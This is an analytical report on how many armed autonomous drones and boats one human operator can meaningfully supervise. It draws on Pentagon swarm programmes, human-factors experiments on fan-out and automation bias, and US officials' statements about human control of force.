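Suppose an operator is directing forty boats, and jamming has cut the links to thirty of them. A careless display would leave all forty icons in place, so an operator who ordered the group to stop would see no error message and believe it had stopped, while thirty boats carried on with their earlier orders. A better display would grey out the thirty and show how old each position was and what each boat would do until the link returned.

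Even with a perfect display, that operator controls only ten boats. The other thirty are following earlier instructions, and nobody can correct them. Counting all forty would overstate the number of vehicles per operator when supervision is weakest.

### From a spoken order to ten boats

The table follows a hypothetical "Line Bravo" order from one operator to ten robot boats. AI Spectrum India, a trade website, lists the main steps in DIU's requirements: the software puts spoken words into a common command format, picks suitable actions from "platform playbooks" (sets of actions for each type of vehicle), and keeps logs for later review. The table adds the steps between them, with checks that such a design makes possible, though a company could leave out some of these checks to save time.

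| Step | What happens | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Software turns speech into text | Whether the text matches the spoken order |
| Interpreting | Software turns the text into standard commands and a condition | Which line on the map it has chosen, and what it will treat as a threat |
| Planning | Software picks actions from the playbooks and divides them among the boats | The whole plan, before sending it |
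| Sending | The network carries each boat's instructions | Which boats have confirmed receipt |
| Carrying out | Each boat holds its position and watches the line | Video and reports, for as long as the link lasts |
| Recording | Software logs the order and the boats' actions | The log, once it is over |

The most important check comes at the second step. "Threat" could mean any fast boat, any armed vessel, or only a vessel that a person has already labelled hostile. Under the broadest definition, a fishing boat returning to port at speed would count as a threat. If the robot boats respond by moving closer and filming, the mistake wastes some battery power, but if they attack, the operator already made that decision by accepting the definition, perhaps without seeing it.

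The operator saves labour by checking once for the whole group. If reading the plan for ten boats takes 20 seconds, that is two seconds per boat. With a hundred boats, it is a fifth of a second per boat, and any mistake in how the plan is defined goes to all hundred.

This makes "translation" a more serious job than some participants in the challenge imply. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that a winning bid led by Applied Intuition, a maker of autonomous vehicles, limits OpenAI's part to converting commanders' voice and other instructions into digital ones. OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Several of Manson's sources said it was important to restrict generative AI to translation. Even with that restriction, any program that translates the Line Bravo order has to apply some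 definition of "threat" or prompt the operator for one.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also among the handful of entrants DIU selected, and Manson's sources expected them to work on the whole project. Google's bid succeeded too, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

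DIU did not select Anthropic, which had proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026) cites a person familiar with the bid, who said a human could still monitor the system and stop it if necessary. That safeguard depends on a working communications link, and DIU had told companies to expect the link to fail.

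### Did the trials exclude weapons?

AI CERTs' *SpaceX Joins DoD Drone Swarms Orchestrator Contest*, a blog post from a company that sells professional certifications, says that DIU forbids direct control of weapons during the challenge's sprints and permits only navigation messages. DIU's announcement mentions no such rule, and neither does Breaking Defense, which quotes the guidance at length.

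Manson's reporting suggests that any exclusion was temporary. She describes five phases that start with software alone and move on to real vehicles. Later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". In the January announcement, Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, said the work would directly affect the "lethality" of autonomous vehicles.

Both accounts could be right. DIU may have barred weapon commands from the early sprints for safety and still want software that will eventually direct armed vehicles. The ban would also restrict one-way attack drones less than it seems to, because they attack by flying into something. An instruction to go to a point can be navigation or an attack, depending on what is there and whether the warhead is armed. The rule in the blog post is best treated as unconfirmed, and as a rule for the trials that the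 military need not follow when it uses the software in war.

### The November announcement

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that it had "advanced" the orchestrator programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes the software as letting one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles across multiple domains. Max Strasiser, chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, said his colleagues and industry were building capabilities that "cut operator workload".

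This is the clearest official statement that the Pentagon wants more vehicles per operator. It is also very loose, since one person directing one drone and one boat would count as directing a mixed fleet across multiple domains. The department did not say how many vehicles were involved, name any winners or report how much the workload had fallen. It promised to publish the results when the challenge ended. The six-month contest began in early 2026 and should have finished by late summer, so the trials have either run late or been expanded.

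The department also tied the software to its purchases, saying the approach would let the military use cheap, expendable drones "in mass" and that capable vehicles alone would not be enough. Kumar had reached much the same view about Replicator. The challenge to produce that software was still unfinished more than three years after Hicks set the first quantity target.

Companies have begun to show products of this kind. In February 2026, Scout AI (2026) released a video of its orchestrator, Fury, turning a commander's plain-language goal into tasks for one ground vehicle and several drones. The company says nobody scripted the actions or drove the vehicles by hand. Scout AI ran and filmed the demonstration itself, with a handful of vehicles and no enemy.

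### Three tanks in Florida

Swarm Forge, a separate Pentagon project, held a public test with live warheads at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026. One lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The Pentagon dated the test to 8 January, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which draws on a company press release, dates it to 13 January.

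The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit and the other three would attack. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. These descriptions could both be accurate if the lead drone found the tanks and the operator then approved them as targets. In that case, the quality of the decision depended on whether the operator had enough time and a clear enough picture to disagree with the drone's choice.

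In both descriptions, one person directed four drones, three of them armed. Auterion (2026) called it a global first for a company, although Ukrainian units had already used Swarmer's software for three-drone attacks in combat. The conditions were easy because the tanks were inflatable and there were no civilians to mistake for a target. The test therefore shows that one person can set off three strikes at once, but it provides little evidence of how well one person can choose three targets.

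The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office then asked companies to bring swarms to a larger trial, planned for 22 to 26 June. It required at least four drones from different makers operating at the same time, the number already flown in January. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) quotes officials as wanting "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm while keeping it under "meaningful human command". These aims are compatible if command means setting the goal and the limits, but conflict if it means judging each target.

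Officials also wanted the software's target recognition to be adjustable during a mission, including the confidence required to label an object. That setting would greatly affect the operator's workload. Suppose a swarm flags objects at 90% confidence and finds five in an hour. If a commander who fears missing a launcher lowers the threshold to 60%, the swarm might flag twenty, most of them tractors and sheds. The operator would then have four times as many objects to judge from the same number of drones.

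Officials conceded in the request to companies that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use massed robotic systems. Doctrine would include rules for who approves a target when one person directs a swarm. According to DefenseScoop, the request did not explicitly address how Swarm Forge would settle such matters.

### Twenty drones, and wingmen for fighter pilots

In December 2025 Auterion announced that it had flown a swarm of 20 drones, a larger group than the one at Camp Blanding, at a US Army exercise in the Pacific. At the exercise, an operator marked four vehicles as targets on a screen, and the drones then attacked them independently. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) reports the chief executive's claim that the software could support hundreds of drones, but does not give the number of people who ran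 the swarm of 20.

According to Defense One, the Navy tested about a dozen autonomous boats in simple manoeuvres years ago, and flew groups of drones through choreographed routines. The hard part of directing many vehicles is getting them to change their plans together when something unexpected happens, without needing a person to solve the problem.

The Air Force is attempting this with bigger aircraft. Its collaborative combat aircraft are jet-powered drones that fly as wingmen to crewed fighters such as the F-35. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that the service wants at least 1,000 of them for strikes, reconnaissance, jamming and drawing enemy fire.

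Anduril designed its version without a stick or throttle for a remote pilot. A person presses a button, and the aircraft taxis to preset points or flies a planned route while staff on the ground oversee it. General Atomics, the other company in the programme's first round, used remote control for its aircraft's first flight to collect better data and reduce risk.

The Air Force's target of 1,000 wingmen doesn't specify how many each pilot would direct. Flying all 1,000 at once would take 500 fighters if each led two, or 200 if each led five. The pilots would also be flying their own aircraft, probably under fire, so they would have much less attention to spare than an operator at a desk. A jammer or decoy would need fewer decisions from them than an armed wingman, so the number a pilot could manage might change between missions, or during one if a wingman on reconnaissance found something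 to attack.

### Would more human involvement make the drones worse?

So far the argument for this software has been that people are scarce. Bryan Clark (2023), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, went further in written testimony for an October 2023 House subcommittee hearing on whether Replicator could work. He argued that automation and direct communication between machines reduce the need for operators to act as intermediaries, and that in most missions "increasing operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than to improve ..."

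Clark gives no measurements for this, but an example shows what he means by an intermediary. Suppose one drone spots a missile launcher and another carries the warhead. In the old arrangement, the first drone's operator reads the coordinates over the radio, and the second drone's operator types them in. This takes perhaps a minute, during which the launcher may move, and either person can get a digit wrong. If the first drone sends the coordinates directly to the second, they arrive at once and without typing errors.

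He supports the wider argument with a comparison to warehouses. Robots that could fully replace a worker are expensive and unreliable, so successful companies use simple carts that bring shelves to people, who still recognise and pick up the objects. Each worker gets more done, and costs rise more slowly than output. In a military version, each operator would direct more vehicles, which would do only what they already do well.

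The comparison also shows a limit to the argument, because adding carts helps only until the people picking up objects can't go any faster. In a swarm, deciding whether something is a legitimate target resembles picking more than carrying shelves. Making that decision involves more than relaying information, so evidence that machines relay information better does not show that they should decide.

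A second reply comes from Clark himself, who says later in the testimony that calling uncrewed vehicles "autonomous" is an overstatement, because they depend on other forces for functions from navigation to logistics, and the longer they operate, the more likely something is to go wrong. In a commentary for the Hudson Institute soon after Replicator's launch, he and Dan Patt advised the Pentagon to assume from the start that operators will make up for the limits of autonomy. They pointed to Navy programmes that had assumed otherwise. The Navy intended its large unmanned surface vessel to deploy for months, but then planned to have operators on board most of the time. It also gave its Orca undersea vehicle shorter missions, because long patrols were infeasible without extensive human support.

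Clark's two views are consistent if people should stay out of routine exchanges between machines and step in when the machines reach their limits. But a military would then need enough operators for the moments when many vehicles need help at once. A jammer can cut off every drone in an area at the same time, and a new kind of decoy can fool all of them, so one person's thirty vehicles may run for an hour without help and then all need it within a minute.

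"Performance" is also a flawed measure if it means the speed of an attack or the number of hits. An operator who pauses to look again at a truck and finds that it is a bus has then lowered performance. By such a measure, much of the operator's work would count as delay, though Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG when the orchestrator challenge began, called the human "the ethical decision maker".

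## How many vehicles can one person supervise when force is involved?

For about twenty years, human-factors researchers have studied how many vehicles one person can handle. This is different from how many vehicles swarm software can direct, which is the number its makers usually advertise. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* links that research to the military's wish to cut manning by moving from several operators per vehicle to several vehicles per operator.

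### Fan-out

The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is called fan-out. It comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* and depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore performance to that level.

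fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can patrol alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. During those nine minutes, the person can spend a minute on each of nine other drones and return to the first just as it needs attention again. The fan-out is therefore 9/1 + 1, or ten, where the "+ 1" counts the first drone.

Ten of these drones would keep a person busy 100% of the time, so one person could supervise all ten only if the drones took turns perfectly and the person never paused. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. A 70% limit would allow seven drones.

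Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction takes more effort as robots are added, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If better software raised the neglect time from nine minutes to 19 and interaction time stayed the same, fan-out would double from 10 to 20. But if the person then needed two minutes per drone to recall its situation and deal with it, fan-out would rise only to 10.5.

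A high fan-out can also be misleading. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it has a longer neglect time, but it gets less done. Experimenters can't see when somebody is thinking about a robot, so in *Fan-out* Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort from measurements of fan-out and of how long robots stayed active.

### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for help. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Their version is:

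fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the drone in the example has a fan-out of 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four. Time spent reorienting after switching between drones also lowers fan-out, although Cummings and Mitchell count it as part of the interaction.

The formula somewhat underestimates how many drones one person can supervise when drones have to queue for help. It counts a drone's two minutes in a queue as lost operator time, even though the operator is helping another drone. Queues also get shorter when there are fewer drones, so a waiting time measured with ten drones doesn't apply to four. Time spent waiting for the operator to notice a problem is closer to a pure loss, because the drone needs help and the operator is doing nothing about it.

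To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were trainee or serving officers, and none had operated drones in the field. After up to two hours of training, they did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four levels of automation the person had.

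At the highest level of automation, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, but predicted capacity still fell by 36%. People whose software suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not effectively control even four. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

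The experiment included weapons, but operators did not have to do the hardest part of using them, which is identifying targets, such as deciding whether a truck is a rocket launcher. The drones launched with assigned targets and time windows, and operators could fire only when a drone was over its target at the right time. Operators did have to judge whether the plan was still valid.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

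The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can. They studied the programme's final exercise in November 2021, when small drones and ground robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

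One commander at a time supervised the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. The commander chose tactics such as "surveil this building", and software usually picked the vehicles and planned their routes. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned these measurements into a score out of 100, and the researchers counted 60 or above as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, reached that level.

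The workload was sometimes too high, despite that average. On the day senior visitors came, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles but was struggling with a failing radio network. Half an hour later, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles working at once, and the workload stayed mostly normal. Faults seem to have affected workload more than the number of vehicles did, although simulated vehicles were also easier to handle because they never got in each other's way.

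The workload scores are weak on visual work, which made up most of the commander's job. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual workload with an average from a model of a different job, supervising a single aircraft. That average didn't rise when the display got crowded, so the estimates may have missed some overloads. Stress probably had the opposite effect, because it raised heart rates and made the work appear more physical than it was.

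The "hundred robots" were 103 different vehicles that the commander used over two hours on the visitors' day, at most thirty of them simulated. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so fewer than 103 vehicles were working at any moment. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it every week. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from the programme, lists five roles around a swarm, including a "swarm health engineer".

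At Fort Campbell, printed codes similar to QR codes stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs. When a robot's camera read a code, software put the matching icon on the commander's display, so nobody had to decide who was an enemy. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could raise the workload.

With real targets, the operator would also need images good enough to judge them by. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Indoors, the vehicles had no link. The exercise therefore suggests that one person can supervise about 100 vehicles under favourable conditions, but it provides no figure for engagement decisions.

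On the last day, another team's swarm covered half the town, and two commanders shared this swarm, splitting the other half between them. One felt that sharing reduced the workload, but the other felt that it added work because they had to talk more and figure out who had caused what near the boundary. Adding a second operator therefore helps somewhat, but may not halve the work.

### Language models and other new controls

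Language models can shorten interaction time by turning an operator's sentence into a plan for many robots. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, using simulated robots dealing with fires, leaks and casualties at a chemical plant. A language model proposed the steps for each task, formal rules excluded impossible orderings, and a scheduler assigned the robots. The operator could confirm or change the plans.

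One person supervised 40 robots this way for 11 minutes and made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds, which left the operator little time to think about anything else. In a separate trial with 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, the system cut interventions by 77% compared with manual planning.

Human intervention can be worth the time it takes. The experts among the volunteers intervened more often than the others and produced better plans. When Chen and colleagues removed the human check, planning took 2.5 seconds instead of 15, but the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the robots finished about 57 tasks instead of 98. Newer language models may need less correction.

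In the trial with real hardware, three operators handled eight robots, or fewer than three per operator. Each operator intervened 16 times in ten minutes.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) points out that supervising a swarm overloads the operator's eyes, and that spoken commands let people keep watching the map. But speech is ambiguous, so the software has to check an order before carrying it out, which uses up some of the time saved.

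Several other recent results are about speed rather than the number of vehicles one person can supervise. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), a language-model interface cut mission time by 64%, but the comparison was with writing the instructions as code. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a swarm 19% faster with upper-body movements than with a hand controller, with no detectable change in total workload. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated missions planned by AI models, but no human took part, so its implications for operators are untested.

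Sudden changes in the number of drones are a problem in themselves. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 drones. One drone vanished from each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it.

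In battle, such a jump could happen when one operator is hit and another takes over the drones. A commander who assigns every operator as many drones as they can handle on a normal day leaves no spare capacity for this. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set a universal limit on drones per person, because the number depends so much on the task.

### How often people approve a mistake

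If software labels the targets, the operator's job becomes checking the labels. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how well people do this and compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official whose advice helped shape Replicator's target.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

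Suppose an operator checks 120 labels an hour and the software gets one in ten wrong. At the cadets' rate, the operator would accept one wrong label an hour, and at the civilians' rate about two. Operators in the field could accept more, because the participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an operator who sees "launcher, 94%" before looking at the picture has no independent judgement to compare it with.

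The cadets' better performance is encouraging for the military, since training may explain it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is also encouraging. Nine of the studies it covers found that people relied too much on AI advice and four did not, but the evidence of overreliance was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more overreliance errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. Better target recognition could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

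People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected this and shot it down. They report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes trials in which people were already right and kept their answer.

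### Thirty seconds, or three

Suppose one person supervises twenty armed drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. That makes two decisions a minute, or 30 seconds each, even if software does all the monitoring. If forty drones reach their targets within two minutes, the person has three seconds for each decision.

An operator with two minutes to decide on forty targets has three seconds for each. That is less than half the time Kahn and colleagues allowed for a simple choice between two kinds of aircraft, and a quarter of the time people in the chemical-plant test spent checking a plan. The operator could press a button forty times in two minutes, but could hardly weigh who was standing near each target.

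Thirty seconds sounds more comfortable, but targets don't arrive at even intervals. If they turn up at random, the average wait before the operator gets to one is:

average wait = *b* × *s* / 2(1 − *b*)

Here *s* is the time each decision takes and *b* is the share of time the operator is busy. With two targets a minute and 20 seconds per decision, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time and a target waits 20 seconds on average. If each decision takes 27 seconds, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to two minutes. By then a moving vehicle may be a kilometre away. This helps explain why performance suffers well before people are busy all the time.

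If each decision in the forty-drone attack took 20 seconds, one person would need more than 13 minutes to make them all. Most of the drones would have to circle while they waited, perhaps within range of the air defences they were meant to overwhelm. Seven people, with five or six drones each, could finish in about two minutes.

Giving the operator a veto does not solve this. If each of the forty drones gave 30 seconds' warning before attacking, as in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, about ten warnings would be active at any moment, and the operator would still have three seconds to review each. Any attack the operator didn't review in time would go ahead.

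The number of vehicles one person can handle depends heavily on how often the vehicles find targets. Suppose each target requires a two-minute decision and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time, which allows 21 decisions an hour. If twelve drones find a total of three targets an hour, one person could make the decisions for 84 drones. If each drone finds a target every ten minutes, the same person could handle three. A commander can't know in advance which rate a battle will be closer to, and it may switch from one to the other within minutes.

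Public evidence on decision times in real wars is thin and disputed. Early reports about Lavender, software Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, said people had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

### Approving targets before launch

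A commander can avoid the queue by deciding on targets before the drones take off. Suppose eight landing craft are unloading at an inlet. The commander starts studying pictures of them at 5:20 and at 6:00 approves attacks on all eight, limited to the surrounding three square kilometres and to the period from 6:20 to 6:40. That allows five minutes for each decision. Forty drones then attack, five to a craft, and nobody has to decide anything in the last two minutes. Sending eighty drones would not shorten the five minutes, because the number of decisions depends on the number of targets.

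This is the most plausible way to give each operator many armed vehicles without losing careful judgement. It also keeps working if the enemy jams the radio link.

The drawback is that the commander approved the attack based on the scene at 6:00. By 6:30, one craft may be carrying wounded soldiers away, and a fishing boat may have tied up beside another. A drone that recognises craft by their shape and position would still attack both.

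The risk grows with the delay. Suppose the situation at a given craft has a 1% chance each minute of changing in a way that would have reversed the decision. After half an hour, 26% of the approvals would be out of date, or about two of the eight. After three hours it would be 84%, or almost seven. The true rate is unknown and surely varies, since a road full of refugees changes much faster than a runway. But long flights across the Pacific would make the problem worse, and on those flights one operator could most easily supervise many vehicles.

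Narrower limits reduce the risk. With a ten-minute window, fewer approvals become outdated, but drones delayed by a headwind have to turn back. Alternatively, a scout can send a fresh picture of the whole inlet just before the attacks, giving the commander a minute to cancel any of the eight. One picture is enough because the craft are close together. If they were on eight beaches, the commander would need eight pictures and would again have a queue to work through.

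A final human check before a strike also needs a working link, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the drones should do if the link fails. If they attack anyway, nobody can correct a mistake, but if they hold back, the enemy can stop the attack with a jammer.

The commanders at Fort Campbell had a milder version of this problem. They loaded mission plans that other people had prepared and launched dozens of vehicles with a few signals. One commander said the plans took little effort to run but gave commanders no real way to change them when new threats appeared. They usually reacted by writing new orders on top of the plan, which was some of their hardest work. They kept sending orders even when position reports fell half a minute or more behind, which the same commander described as "flying blind."

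Advance approval can also just move the queue to an earlier stage. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in a US Army corps, using software called the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If staffs can prepare lists that much faster, commanders may get far longer ones to approve. Forty minutes allows five minutes each for eight targets but three seconds each for 800, the same as in the attack by forty drones.

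### What the experiments leave out

The main experiments asked people to do quite different things:

| Experiment | People | Vehicles for each person | Length | Judgement about a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12, mostly trainee or serving officers | 4, simulated | Two 30-minute sessions | Whether to go ahead with attacks on assigned targets |
| Adams and colleagues | 2 developers of the system | About 100 over a shift, some simulated | 1 to 3.5 hours | None; printed codes identified everything |
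| Hunt and colleagues | 34 online volunteers | 4 to 24, on video | 7 seconds a clip | None |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | 1 operator | 40, simulated | 11 minutes | None; rescue work |
| Chen and colleagues, hardware | 3 operators | Fewer than 3 | 10 minutes | None; rescue work |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | None; pictures only | About 12 minutes for cadets | Friendly or hostile aircraft |

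None of these experiments required a person to supervise many vehicles and identify targets at the same time. The experiments with large swarms left out identification, and the one that tested identification had no vehicles. The two tasks compete for the same attention, so we can't assume that one person could supervise 100 vehicles, as in one study, with the 8% error rate found in another. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator that could test both tasks together, in which one operator's aircraft, boats and undersea vehicles have to identify and attack several enemies.

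Nobody in these experiments could kill anyone, and it is hard to know which way that biases the results. Real operators might look more carefully because lives depend on it, or they might rush because a missed launcher could kill their friends.

The results are almost certainly too optimistic because they don't account for deliberate jamming and deception. Fort Campbell's network failed by accident, and those failures produced some of the heaviest workloads. An enemy would try to cause such failures at the worst moment and also use decoys to fill the operator's queue with false targets.

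Short sessions probably also make operators' performance look better than it would be over a full shift. One of the Fort Campbell commanders reported feeling physically tired towards the end of shifts of more than three hours, and military shifts can last much longer. Cummings and Mitchell note that people also lose track of a situation when they are bored, so long quiet periods are a risk. An operator who has watched eighty drones find nothing for six hours may judge the first target poorly.

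## What have officials said about human supervision at this scale?

Experiments can inform a limit on how many armed drones one operator may supervise, but someone in authority has to set it. In more than three years of speeches, press sessions and memos, American officials have promised that people will remain responsible for the use of force and will understand what the machines are doing. They don't seem to have publicly given a number of vehicles per operator.

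### What a promise could cover

In the earlier attack by forty drones on eight landing craft, the number of human decisions required would depend on what officials promise. A decision for every weapon would require forty, a decision for every engagement (meaning every target) would require eight, and a decision for the mission would require one.

In each case, an official could truthfully say that a human decided. But going from forty drones to four hundred makes it harder to keep a promise of human supervision over every weapon, but no harder to keep a promise of supervision over the mission.

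### Hicks in 2023 and 2024

When Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, she said the department would develop and field it "in line with our responsible and ethical approach to AI and autonomous systems". The War Zone took this as a hint that humans might stay in the loop for decisions about lethal force, but that approach also allows a commander to set limits before launch and let the weapon select its targets.

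In the same speech she said the machines should keep working when bandwidth was "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied", which she meant as an advantage over China. Nobody can supervise a drone whose link has failed, so for some missions people would have to exercise their judgment before launch.

Hicks talked about scale mainly as a manufacturing problem. Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023) reports that in the question session she called scaling the part that "still feels quite elusive", and asked how the department could get thousands of systems produced and delivered to troops. Eric Pahon, a Pentagon spokesman, told The Hill for *Inside America’s plans for an autonomous, AI-powered military* that one cheap drone could carry a bomb, take weather readings or do surveillance, and added, "I've got thousands of them, no big deal." He thought getting all the technology to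 communicate might be a challenge, but didn't mention who would supervise it.

In a second speech, on 6 September 2023, Hicks told a conference that it was "time to scale", The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* reports. She asked the audience to imagine pods of vehicles afloat, constellations in orbit and flocks in the air. Klare's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) reports that she said some would only gather intelligence and others would carry weapons. An assurance about the use of force applies only to the armed vehicles.

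That month she also said Replicator involved no new funding or personnel, according to The Hill. She very likely meant it needed no new Pentagon office, since a steering committee was to guide it. If she also meant no new operators, existing troops would have had to run several thousand more vehicles.

In November 2023 Hicks told reporters that under department policy a human is always responsible for the use of force. This is her firmest statement on the subject, but being responsible for a drone doesn't require supervising it. A commander can be responsible for drones that nobody is watching, just as a ship's captain remains responsible while asleep, so one person could in principle be responsible for ten thousand drones.

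Hicks discussed Replicator again at a press session on 21 November. The department's own summary, *Hicks* (Garamone, 2023), describes Replicator's vehicles as "self-piloting ships and uncrewed aircraft". Self-piloting reduces the work of supervising vehicles, but it does not determine who makes the engagement decisions.

In August 2024, Hicks said in a department news story, which Air University republished, that the effort included connecting the drones to wider command networks and was part of working out how to use such systems. She added, "We're going beyond swapping out crewed systems with uncrewed systems". A straight swap would replace each pilot with a remote operator. Going beyond it could mean giving each operator several vehicles, but it could equally mean new tactics with the same crews.

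### Hegseth's department in 2025 and 2026

Hegseth has talked mostly about speed and quantity. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said at the National War College in November 2025 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). He also said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is to accept more failed purchases so that troops don't go without equipment. This works if the failures show up before a battle, but if a drone's target recognition fails during one, the acquisition risk has become an operational risk.

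On 9 January 2026 he ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. The dispute is evidence that officials did not want a supplier to set the limits. It is weaker evidence of the limits they would set themselves, but it makes the department's own rules more important.

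Four days after Hegseth's order, Lieutenant General Donovan set the most demanding standard on record for human supervision. In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement of the orchestrator challenge, he said the department had to ensure that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

"Always" is hard to reconcile with the challenge, because its software has to cope with broken links. Donovan also said he wanted to act at "increased speed and tempo" to overwhelm adversaries, which leaves operators less time to understand the system. The promise is easier to keep if "the system" means the swarm as a whole, since an operator may know that forty boats are guarding a strait, and why, without knowing what each boat has just detected.

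In the same announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that companies would work alongside operators and show that their products worked in operational conditions, and that successful ones would move straight to contracts for fielding "at scale". These trials could measure how many vehicles an operator can handle, though Michael didn't promise that they would.

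The one-sentence mission statement of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention supervision. A rule on supervision would more likely appear in the implementation guidance that, according to Vincent, West and Strasiser were due to send to the forces by 4 December.

The table compares the statements on the same questions. It covers the passages that officials and reporters published, and "none" means only that the official did not raise the matter in those passages.

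| Date and speaker | What supervision applies to | Vehicles per operator | Time for a decision | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2023, Hicks | Unspecified; a "responsible and ethical approach" | None | None | Thousands, as a production problem |
| 6 September 2023, Hicks | None | None | None | Pods, constellations and flocks |
| November 2023, Hicks to reporters | The use of force, with no unit given | None | None | Thousands of self-piloting vehicles |
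| August 2024, Hicks | None | None | None | Production and new ways of operating |
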